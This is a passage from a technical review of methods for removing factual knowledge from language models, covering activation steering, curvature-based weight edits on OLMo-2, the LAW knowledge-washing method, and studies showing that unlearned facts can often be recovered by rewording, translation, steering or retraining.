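The structure of an MLP layer suggests why a single direction is not enough. Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Steering Information Utility in Key-Value Memory for Language Model Post-Training*, write the layer's output as a weighted sum:

MLP(h) = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₘvₘ

Each neuron has a fixed vector vᵢ in the weights and a coefficient kᵢ that depends on the current hidden state, so different prompts activate different mixtures of these vectors. Given the prompt "France, whose capital,", some coefficients become large, and the matching vectors push the state toward "Paris".

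Suppose an engineer removes a direction u from the layer's output. Each vᵢ then loses its component along u and keeps everything else. Let p be the total push toward "Paris" that the layer produces for France, and r the push toward "Rome" that it produces for Italy. After the removal, the difference between them is

(p − r) − ((p − r)·u)u

The difference between the two outputs is zero only if p − r is parallel to u. Otherwise, later layers can still use the difference to choose the right city. To erase all facts, u would also have to be parallel to the difference between the vectors for 1789 and 1848, for oxygen and nitrogen, and for every other pair of answers the model can distinguish.

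The number of directions that can be removed is limited, because Gemma-2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions and removing that many independent directions leaves nothing. The model's facts far outnumber its dimensions, so they have to share directions with one another and with the rest of language. Removing the directions that distinguish Paris from Rome would also make it harder for the model to read about those cities, just as deleting a feature for Paris could.

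A single direction could block all recall if recall depended on a common signal, and some evidence supports this idea. Minder and colleagues found that remembered answers enter Llama-3.1's hidden state mainly in layers 13 to 18, whereas answers from the passage enter after layer 24, so the two partly use different mechanisms. Blocking only the first mechanism might stop the model from recalling facts while leaving it able to take answers from a passage. But layer 24 also played a crucial part in producing remembered answers, and nobody has found a direction that blocks recall when there is no passage. Even if one exists, using it would suppress the facts without removing them from the model.

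### What stronger steering does to fluency

An engineer who finds that a small α leaves too much knowledge will be tempted to increase it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what this costs. In a simplified model, they proved that near α = 0 the average prediction penalty rises by approximately

Cα²

where C is zero or positive and depends on the vector and the text. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage, and pushing in either direction does harm. They found the same U-shaped curve in eleven language models, which they tested on a million tokens of web text. The benefit grows differently. The probability that the output expresses the intended concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, so beyond some point a stronger push achieves little more.

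At very large α the prompt stops mattering, because transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before predicting the next word. In the earlier example, adding 100v to (3, 1, 2) gives (63, 81, 2), which is (0.61, 0.79, 0.02) after rescaling to length 1. That is almost exactly v, with little left of the original state. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered toward joy with α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter". At some strengths the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated.

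Tests on personality traits and other concepts show the same pattern. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait was strongest at low to moderate α and weakened beyond that, while coherence and relevance fell as α increased, approaching zero at the highest settings. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levelled off as α increased, but perplexity and repetition rose sharply.

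Moderate steering can leave writing nearly intact and still damage other abilities. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, steered Llama-3.1 8B away from harmful output using selected sparse features. The model's fluency score fell only from 4.04 to 3.92, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed at about 58%, but its accuracy on maths word problems fell from 44.0% to 39.4%. The fluency score is based on short sequences of words, so it detects repetition better than grammatical mistakes.

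Directional ablation has no α to set too high, and ablating the same direction twice in a row does nothing more than ablating it once. The damage depends instead on how many directions the engineer removes. Removing k perpendicular directions v₁ to vₖ takes away the following share of the squared length of any other direction g:

(g·v₁)² + (g·v₂)² + … + (g·vₖ)²

Removing k random directions from Gemma-2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would remove, on average, k/2,304 of each direction used for grammar. That is about 10% for 230 directions and half for 1,152. Removing directions that carry knowledge could do more or less harm than removing random ones, depending on how much they overlap with the directions used for grammar. The harm also depends on the text the model is processing, because removing v changes almost nothing where h·v is close to zero.

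## Deleting the weight directions that few inputs use

Steering leaves a model's facts in its weights, and a hidden state has too few dimensions to give every fact its own removable direction. But each MLP weight matrix in the open model OLMo-2 7B contains about 45 million numbers, and researchers can split it into that many components. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split several matrices this way and deleted the components that matter for few inputs.

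The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, were targeting recitation, where a model reproduces its training text word for word. They also had a broader aim, and their paper *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wants to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core". The edit removed some facts as well as recited passages, although the researchers hadn't specified which facts to remove.

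### Why memorised passages look flat on average

Suppose an engineer moves a model's weights a small distance ε in some direction and measures the prediction penalty on one text. If the penalty was at its lowest point before the move, it rises by approximately

½cε²

where c is the curvature in that direction. When c is 100, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty. When c is 1, the same move adds only 0.005. These are directions in the space of weights, which has one dimension for every weight, and not in the much smaller space of hidden states.

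Earlier research found that a model's loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, so the model can reproduce the example only while certain weights stay very close to their current values. The model can usually still predict text that follows general patterns after larger changes to those weights.

Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this. A model might, for example, have memorised 1,000 passages, each with a private direction whose curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Every passage also depends on one shared direction, perhaps for subject-verb agreement, with a curvature of 5. Averaging leaves the shared direction's curvature at 5 but reduces each private direction's curvature to 100/1,000, or 0.1. A private direction therefore has 20 times the shared direction's curvature on its own passage, but only a fiftieth of it on average.

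An engineer can therefore look for memorised material without a list of what the model has memorised. But a flat direction may instead do nothing, or it may support a useful skill that few texts require.

### How the edit works

A complete table of curvatures for 45 million weights would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. The researchers used an approximation from 2015 called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices:

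A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the list of numbers entering the weight matrix W, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes with each number leaving it. A therefore records which inputs tend to be large together, and G records which outputs tend to affect the penalty together. The researchers computed both from about 20 million tokens of training text. (*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses the same approximation to remove a listed set of texts.)

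The next step is to find the eigenvectors of A and G, which are perpendicular directions that each matrix stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue. For an eigenvector vⱼ of A, the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the inputs along vⱼ. For an eigenvector uᵢ of G, the eigenvalue λᵢ is the average squared size of the gradients along uᵢ. Each pair of eigenvectors defines one component of W, which takes whatever the input contains along vⱼ and adds a multiple of it to the output along uᵢ. The multiple is

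Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and the component's curvature mass is

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

A component's mass is large only if inputs often extend along vⱼ and the penalty is sensitive to changes along uᵢ. The engineer keeps just enough of the highest-mass components to make up a chosen share of the total mass, sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest, and rebuilds W.

A matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows what this does. With a semicolon between rows, let

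A = [5 4; 4 5], G = [3 0; 0 2], W = [3 1; 2 4]

The eigenvectors of A are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, so the two inputs usually rise and fall together and seldom move in opposite directions. The eigenvectors of G are the two output axes, with eigenvalues 3 and 2.

| Component | Cᵢⱼ | Curvature mass |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs together → output 1 | 2.83 | 3 × 9 = 27 |
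| Inputs together → output 2 | 4.24 | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| Inputs opposed → output 1 | 1.41 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Inputs opposed → output 2 | −1.41 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The total mass is 50, so keeping at least 60% of it means keeping the first two components. Deleting the other two turns W into [2 2; 3 3]. The common input (1, 1) still produces (4, 6). The rare input (1, −1) produced (2, −2) before the deletion and now produces (0, 0). If the model needed that difference to recall who runs a small company, it can no longer do so. It would also lose any grammar rule that depended on the same difference.

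Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, and kept 60% of the curvature mass. They chose these settings by trying several thresholds and groups of layers on passages that the model was known to recite. The curvature calculation needs no such passages.

### From recitation to reasoning

The main test used passages from the model's training text. Given the first 64 tokens, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. In a second test, the models had to supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which had not been used to choose the settings. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on a list of passages to forget, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model it edited still recited 60.0%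 of the quotations.

The researchers then gave the edited model a wide range of other tests. Its scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logic, 93% to 99% on open-book questions, 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
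| CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense) | 75.1 | 73.1 | 97% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Relations (such as a country's capital) | 74.9 | 64.4 | 86% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| PopQA (plain factual questions) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |

Measurements of the hidden states are consistent with this order. When the model recites a passage, its states interact with the flattest half of the components about 1.6 times as strongly as when it answers multiple-choice science questions. States from arithmetic and closed-book trivia look more like those from recitation, and states from logic look more like those from ordinary text.

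Comparing different tests can be misleading, however. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026), a study of damaged and compressed models, found that how well an ability survives depends as much on the format of the answer as on the task. The two versions of TriviaQA are therefore the best comparison in the table, because they use the same questions. The score fell by 13.2 points without the passage and by 4.0 points with it, which is good evidence that the edit harms recall more than reading. But the original model did slightly better without the passage than with it, so it may have answered many of the "open-book" questions from memory. Passages about imaginary countries would be a better test of reading, because the model could not already know the answers.

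The gains in logic also deserve some caution. Merullo and colleagues illustrate them with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the original model wrongly judged true and the edited model judged false. But in its working, the edited model grouped the expression incorrectly and judged "False or not (True)" to be true, two mistakes that happened to cancel out. The score on such expressions rose by 4.8 points. On puzzles about the order of several objects, it rose by 4.4 points with three objects, stayed the same with five and fell by 2.4 points with seven, so the safest reading is that the edit left the model's logic roughly unchanged.

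### Common facts survive and arithmetic does not

After the edit, the model kept at least about three-quarters of its closed-book accuracy, and its common sense, the other part of world knowledge, hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, its history score fell from 34.7% to 33.1%, while its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. If the edit had removed facts and spared skills, the history score should have fallen more than the mathematics score.

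Most of the edited model's mathematical mistakes are in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same working as the original model until it added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that each handle only a narrow range of numbers. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, but in either case few inputs would use the directions needed for arithmetic.

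How often a direction is used also helps explain why the model loses some facts more than others. The researchers compared 26 kinds of factual relation, ordered by how often the two names in a fact appear together in text. This ordering is approximate because it comes from an older OLMo model with different training text. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. Relations also differ in other ways (chief executives change more often than largest cities do), so frequency may not account for the whole difference.

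Other research supports it, though. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* reports that compressing models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by deleting weights or storing them less precisely, also removes rare answers first and keeps common knowledge. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern during training, where smaller models use their neurons for frequent or simple tasks and only larger ones retain the rare and complex ones.

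The edit therefore seems to divide a model between what many inputs use and what few inputs use. This line crosses the one between facts and language:

| | Many inputs use it | Few inputs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The capital of France: kept | The head of a small company: often lost |
| Language | "The keys are": probably kept | The grammar of a rare verb: untested |

Deleting the weight directions that few inputs use may be good enough to stop a model from reciting obscure passages. It is the wrong method for removing all world knowledge, because the best-known facts are among the last to go. Keeping less than 60% of the curvature mass, or editing more than three layers, would presumably remove more facts. But an edit strong enough to remove a fact as well known as the capital of France would probably also remove a good deal of uncommon language.

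Goodfire suggests applying the edit and then training a few useful abilities, such as arithmetic, back into the model. This could restore those abilities, but it wouldn't remove the common facts that survived the edit.

### What happened to fluency

The edited model still writes recognisable English. Merullo and colleagues print about 20 of its short continuations, and most are well formed. The original model recited a Bible verse in which "the wedding was furnished with guests". The edited model kept the content but lost the exact wording, writing that "the wedding hall was filled with guests". Given the start of the US constitution, it still recited the next words exactly.

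The edited model made some errors. It wrote "the 'The Great Gatsby'", with an extra article, and kept repeating "toil and trouble" after a line from Macbeth. It correctly completed a sentence about the capital of France with "Paris", but then repeated the sentence. The original model also repeated itself on some prompts. Each printed continuation is only about 50 characters long, which is enough to rule out the gibberish that BalancedSubnet often produced ("measure measure measure"), but not to show that the edited model can write a good page. The sheep problem is slightly better evidence, since the model wrote several correct sentences in a row.

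Perplexity on ordinary text rose 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, which is an added loss of about 0.18 nats per token. If the added loss were spread evenly, each correct token would be about 17% less likely, which would be barely noticeable. If it all fell on one token in 20, those tokens would be about 38 times less likely, and the model might no longer produce most names and dates correctly or might often make grammatical mistakes. Merullo and colleagues report only the overall perplexity, which fits either pattern.

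An average such as perplexity can also hide serious damage. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) made roughly the opposite edit in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleting the strongest 1% of directions in selected weight matrices. Four models kept 42% to 89% of their scores on five reasoning tests, but their perplexity barely changed.

The closest thing to a grammar test in the original study is an exercise on adjective order, in which "big red ball" is right and "red big ball" is wrong. The score fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, which is 11 more mistakes in 250 questions and could be partly chance. The model also has to pick the better of two sentences, so a wrong answer might not reflect how it writes.

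Merullo and colleagues did not use minimal pairs, and an ordinary set such as BLiMP might not be enough. Most of its sentences use familiar words, and an edit based on frequency is likely to spare the grammar of those words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) is a more suitable test because it puts rare words into minimal pairs. Even in unedited models, rare words lower accuracy mainly where the correct choice depends on the particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object, and have little effect on agreement. If the edit deletes what the model knows about rare verbs, the accuracy gap between common and rare words should widen.

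Irregular verbs need the same care. "Went" and "took" are so common that the edit probably wouldn't affect them, so rarer forms like "strove" and "forsook" would be a better test.

### Whether the passages are gone

Although the edit changes the weights permanently, Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it fully removes memories. They expect memorised text to resurface after further training, but they did not test this. When they changed the position of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, so some of what the edit had blocked was evidently still in the model.

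Their recitation tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. A passage counts as suppressed if a single token changes, even when the correct one is a close second. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to a different method, which edits the output of a few neurons for each unwanted passage. The researchers generated 21 continuations of every prompt, some by sampling less likely words, and counted the passage as recovered if any continuation closely matched it. After the edits, 24% of 634 passages were still recoverable from an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The curvature edit might do better or worse on this test, but the 3.4% figure probably underestimates what a determined user could extract.

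Nor did anyone try to recover the lost facts, so "suppressed" is the safer description for them as well as for the passages.

### Later tests of the idea

Merullo and colleagues also found the separation between shared and private directions in a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The edit cut its recitation of training passages from 98.5% to 2.8% and raised its perplexity from 23.19 to 26.53. They then trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and was more accurate on new photographs. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the language results, lists the original figures as its targets but reports no results.

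Attention may also contain parts that models rarely need. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that models could do without when predicting ordinary text. The models recited far fewer passages, and their perplexity stayed the same or improved. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced recitation even more, but it severely damaged the models' language.

The closest independent study, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), used networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature matrix exactly. One was an image classifier that had memorised 500 pictures of random noise along with its ordinary photographs. When only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer were kept, the classifier remained almost as accurate on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise pictures.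 In the last layer, this method could not separate the two kinds of picture. An edit that works in layers 23 to 25 of one model may therefore fail in other layers.

Their mathematical analysis of a simple linear model shows how such an edit can delete something useful. The model has r useful features and d noise features, each noise feature has a variance of 1, and there are n training examples. A useful feature becomes mixed up with the noise if its variance is below

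1 + √(d/(n − r))

With 100 noise features and n − r equal to 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 3 exceeds it and is kept, but one with a variance of 1.2 is deleted along with the noise. A language model could lose rare grammar in a similar way.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that the result depends on which data they used to measure curvature. They trained another classifier on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, the memorised labels separated clearly from the general skill in some layers where the two were otherwise mixed.

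This suggests a way to make deletion depend more on whether a direction stores facts and less on how often it is used. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on a general mixture of training text, in which thousands of passages depend on knowing about Paris, so the directions for Paris counted as shared. An engineer could instead measure it on varied, grammatical text that requires almost no outside knowledge, such as stories about invented places that supply all the necessary details. Directions that only help the model recall facts should then have low curvature, however famous the facts are, and the text could include rare verbs often enough to protect their grammar. This experiment has not yet been done, and the facts would still be hard to delete if they share directions with the meanings of ordinary words.

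## Washing a large set of facts out of the weights

Unlike the curvature edit, machine unlearning starts with a list of what to delete, so an engineer can aim it at particular facts. The engineer names part of the training data as the forget set, treats the rest as the retain set, and tries to make the trained model match one trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it takes too much compute to repeat for every request, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights.

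In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to delete tens of thousands of facts from a model at once while keeping its reasoning, which they define as the ability to do tasks that don't rely on prior knowledge of a subject.

### Why ordinary unlearning can wreck a model

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. It raises the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, so "Paris" becomes less likely after "The capital of France is".

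Ordinary training and gradient ascent both push on the logit of the correct token with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The push fades during ordinary training as p approaches 1, but grows to its maximum during gradient ascent as p approaches 0. Because the push stays strong and the penalty has no upper limit, gradient ascent keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped answering "Paris".

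Gradient ascent is also indiscriminate. Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that a model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting the capital of France, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that an answer should follow "is". The last two would damage its language. When they compared the weight changes for different facts, they found that unlearning the Paris sentence also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. This may do little harm when removing one fact, but removing thousands pushes the shared weights the same way thousands of times.

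The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Wang and colleagues object that this requires knowing in advance which abilities to protect.

### The washing objective

The LAW (Large Scale Washing) method changes only the last weight matrix of the MLP in a few layers. It builds on MEMIT, a 2023 method that extends ROME from one edit to thousands. All three methods treat this matrix, W, as a memory. The list of numbers entering W is a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. For "ChatGPT is developed by", the key is what enters W at the word "by", and the value pushes the model toward "OpenAI".

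Let the columns of K be all the keys that W has to handle, and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training found the best possible fit, the W that minimises ‖WK − V‖², where ‖M‖² means the sum of the squared entries of M. Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Ideally, the engineer would now fit W again without the keys of the unwanted facts, K_w. But nobody has the full list of keys and values. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the whole fit and subtract a term for the unwanted facts, looking for the change Δ that minimises

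‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² − γ‖(W + Δ)K_w − V_w‖²

where γ sets how much forgetting counts. The first term expands to

‖ΔK‖² + 2 tr(ΔK(WK − V)ᵀ) + ‖WK − V‖²

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The middle part is zero because WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, and the last part doesn't depend on Δ, so only ‖ΔK‖² matters. In the second term V_w is unknown too, and the researchers replace it with WK_w, the matrix's current output for those facts. This leaves

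‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔK_w‖²

A good value of γ is hard to find, so they turn the first part into a limit:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖², subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

LAW changes the output for the unwanted facts as much as it can while keeping the change over all keys below a share β. Computing ‖ΔK‖² requires only KKᵀ, which the researchers estimate from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Suppose each key has two numbers that are uncorrelated over ordinary text, where the squares of the first add up to 99 and those of the second to 1. An unwanted fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). If β is 0.1, ‖ΔK‖² can be at most 10. The squared change in the fact's output is about 0.04 if the edit reaches this limit by changing only the weights that multiply the first number, and 6.4 if it changes only those that multiply the second. Like the curvature edit, washing therefore works mainly through inputs that ordinary text seldom uses,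 which should protect common grammar better than rare grammar.

The objective pushes the output away from the old answer, but not toward what a model never trained on the fact would produce. A large change in output is therefore not in itself evidence that the fact was removed.

The search for Δ also depends on its starting point. Wang and colleagues start from a MEMIT edit that makes the model end the text where the answer should be, and then allow 10% more disturbance than that edit causes. In a test with β fixed at 0.2, GPT-2 XL still recalled 88% of one set of facts when the search started from random numbers, but only 0.1% when it started from the MEMIT edit. The researchers wash several layers in turn, and before each one they drop from the set any facts the model no longer recalls.

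### What the models forgot

The experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both were old by 2025, but MEMIT had worked poorly when the researchers adapted it to Llama-2 7B. Two existing collections supplied about 20,000 facts each, and a new one, drawn from Wikipedia, supplied 332,036. A fact counted as recalled if the right answer appeared in the next ten tokens. The researchers washed only facts that a model already recalled, which left 26,896 from the Wikipedia set for GPT-2 XL and 40,182 for GPT-J.

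The table gives the results for the Wikipedia set. The "Who's Harry Potter" method trains a second model further on the unwanted text and then pushes the first model away from the second.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: facts recalled | GPT-2 XL: reasoning | GPT-J: facts recalled | GPT-J: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 65.6% |
| LAW | 19.3% | 48.3% | 13.9% | 63.9% |
| MEMIT | 29.7% | 50.3% | 25.4% | 64.4% |
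| Training to end the text | 4.5% | 33.1% | 1.6% | 48.7% |
| The same, scoring only the answer | 0% | 19.8% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 16.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gradient ascent on the answer only | 0% | 16.5% | 0.04% | 17.0% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.7% | 29.1% | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The reasoning score averages three tests. Guessing scores about 25% on the two multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on the third, so a model that only guessed would average about 17%. Gradient ascent reduced both models to that level. After LAW, the models kept nearly all of their reasoning score, but GPT-J could still state about one in seven of the washed facts.

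On the two smaller collections, LAW cut GPT-2 XL's recall to 0.5% and 10.9%. For GPT-J, the main results give 0% and 3.1%, but the appendices to the 2024 preprint, *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, give 4.5% and 8.6%.

These tests measure reasoning only loosely. One asks for the last word of a story passage, one tests everyday common sense, and one asks easy school science questions. A model with no world knowledge should fail the common sense and science tests, so the stable scores suggest that LAW left most knowledge outside its list intact. On 1,000 other facts from Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL's score fell only from 0.085 to 0.074 (out of 1). This would suit someone who wants to remove a list of private details. But LAW's list held about 2% of the 16 million facts the researchers had extracted from Wikipedia, and removing all world knowledge this way would require writing all of it down first.

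Wang and colleagues measured fluency only through perplexity, on 1,000 educational web pages. Washing the Wikipedia set raised the average penalty per token from 2.66 to 2.75 in GPT-2 XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 in GPT-J, so perplexity rose by about 9% and 12%. After gradient ascent on the answers, the penalties were 97 and 122. A model that gave each of its roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a penalty of about 10.8, so these models were assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

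*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines a measure that would help show how much of this rise came from worse grammar. By this measure, unlearning succeeds if the probability of the correct factual token falls to about that of a guess, while the average penalty on function tokens, which carry grammar and structure, rises by no more than a set tolerance. No one has tested washing this way or with minimal pairs.

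The few printed samples are mixed. When the correct answer was "Norway", the washed GPT-2 XL wrote "Denmark", which is wrong but well formed. Given "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes", which should continue "in Portuguese", it wrote "iban chat". After gradient ascent on the answers, the model completed the same sentence with "synonymous synonymous synonymous".

### Whether the facts are gone

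Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 and that the model had learned this instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

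I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that one tells about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers try to get the fact back instead.

Rewording the question is the easiest way to try to recover a washed fact, and LAW holds up well against it. GPT-J correctly answered 69.7% of reworded questions from one of the smaller collections before washing and 0.4% afterwards. On the other collection, its score fell from 50.6% to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues don't report trying to recover facts by asking in other languages, examining the hidden states or retraining the model, so whether LAW removes facts or suppresses them is unknown. Studies of other unlearning methods mostly suggest that those methods suppress facts.

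A model can often still recall an unlearned fact when asked in another language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know" about two of the authors. When Qwen2.5 7B had learned the facts in German, unlearning them in German cut its score on German questions from 90 to 4. Unlearning them in English cut it to 49, and in Chinese only to 87. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that unlearning transfers partly between languages, and that it works better when done in several languages together. Deleting facts only in English may therefore leave them available in other languages.

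Xiang and colleagues then measured how unlearning had shifted the hidden states and steered the models in the opposite direction. Steering with a single vector restored 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2 9B. They did no retraining, and one vector could hardly contain the answers to forty different questions, so the answers must have come largely from the weights. However, training a model to say "I don't know" is close to teaching it to refuse, so this kind of unlearning should be among the easiest to undo.

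Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, searched the hidden states. They used one model that knew the facts, one that had never seen them, and one that had unlearned them. As the first model read a sentence containing a fact, they replaced its hidden states at one layer, where it was about to predict the answer, with those of the model that had never seen the fact. The log-probability of the answer fell by some amount a. They repeated this with the states of the unlearned model and got a fall of b. If those states still carry the fact, the first model can use them, and b is close to zero. The score is

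(sum of b over layers) / (sum of a over layers)

counting only layers where a exceeds 0.05, and keeping each b between 0 and a. A score of 1 means that the fact is as absent as if the model had never seen it, and 0 means that it is intact. In one example, a was 1.299 at layer 13 and b was 0.299, so unlearning had erased only 23% of what that layer carried.

A model that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 0.076 overall, so it still held nearly all the facts. With the settings that looked best from the outside, eight methods scored between 0.25 and 0.87. Only two passed 0.77, the value that best separated models trained on the facts from models that were not. The tested model had 1 billion parameters and had learned about invented authors in a short extra round of training. Such facts may be easier to erase than those learned in pretraining.

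Retraining is the most revealing way to try to recover unlearned facts, but it can teach the model those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four-fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on that fifth after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts Llama-3 8B learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested.

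For random birthdays that the model had learned in extra training, two of the three methods brought recovery below 35%. The questions had four options, so even a model that had lost every birthday would guess some correctly. The low recovery supports the doubt about the invented facts used to test FeatureErase. It doesn't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on some would not bring back the others.

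Later work found the same weakness. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied 100 successive unlearning requests, for scientific abstracts and computer code, to a model with 6 billion parameters. Gradient ascent cut the model's accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the material to be forgotten, and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the material to be kept. Brief retraining on the forgotten material brought the scores back to 80.0% and 65.0%. Some of the recovery on the forgotten material could be new learning, but the recovery on the kept material is harder to explain that way, because the retraining did not include it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that most gradient-based methods only suppress the model's outputs.

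### What else is lost

Unlearning damages related knowledge even when the targeted facts survive in the weights. *RippleBench* (2025) measured accuracy on questions at increasing distances in meaning from an unlearned biology topic. Accuracy dropped near the topic and, for nearly all methods, recovered with distance. The same methods had shown only minimal losses on general exams. The drop was much larger on the exact questions the forget set was based on than on other questions about the same topic, so the methods harmed nearby knowledge without removing the topic itself.

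How strongly a fact is connected to others affects whether it is removed. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), before unlearning, models were better at recalling facts with many strong links to other facts (correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, the correlations became negative (−0.14 to −0.25), and the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The study's explanation is that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. A fact about France also shares weights with the meanings of ordinary words, so a long forget set could damage those meanings in the same way.

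LAW's limit β shows what a more thorough deletion costs. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on one of the smaller collections:

| β | Facts recalled | Reasoning | Perplexity on story passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwashed | 100% | 51.1% | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 50.6% | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 48.3% | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 38.5% | 36.2 |

Removing the first half of the facts barely raises perplexity, but going from 12.6% to 2.4% nearly triples it. Newer models may be no harder to damage. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), which tested models including Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, reports that MEMIT and ROME, like gradient ascent, could leave a model unusable.

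Accepting more damage to the model doesn't guarantee removal. Deeb and Roger pushed one method until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. Xu and colleagues did prevent recovery by raising the learning rate, but the model then scored 0% on everything, and retraining raised that only to about 2%. Their best compromise cut accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. It also lowered accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep by 14 points. They did not retrain this model on the forgotten material itself.

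Sondej and Yang suggest that deep removal and low damage may go together. Across 50 unlearning runs, the forgetting that happened before the model's general loss had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, but retraining reversed most of the later forgetting. They attribute the later forgetting to damaged general abilities, which almost any related text can repair. Their method therefore finds the directions that many of the texts share, in both the activations and the gradients, and removes them before computing each weight update, so that what remains is more specific to the fact.

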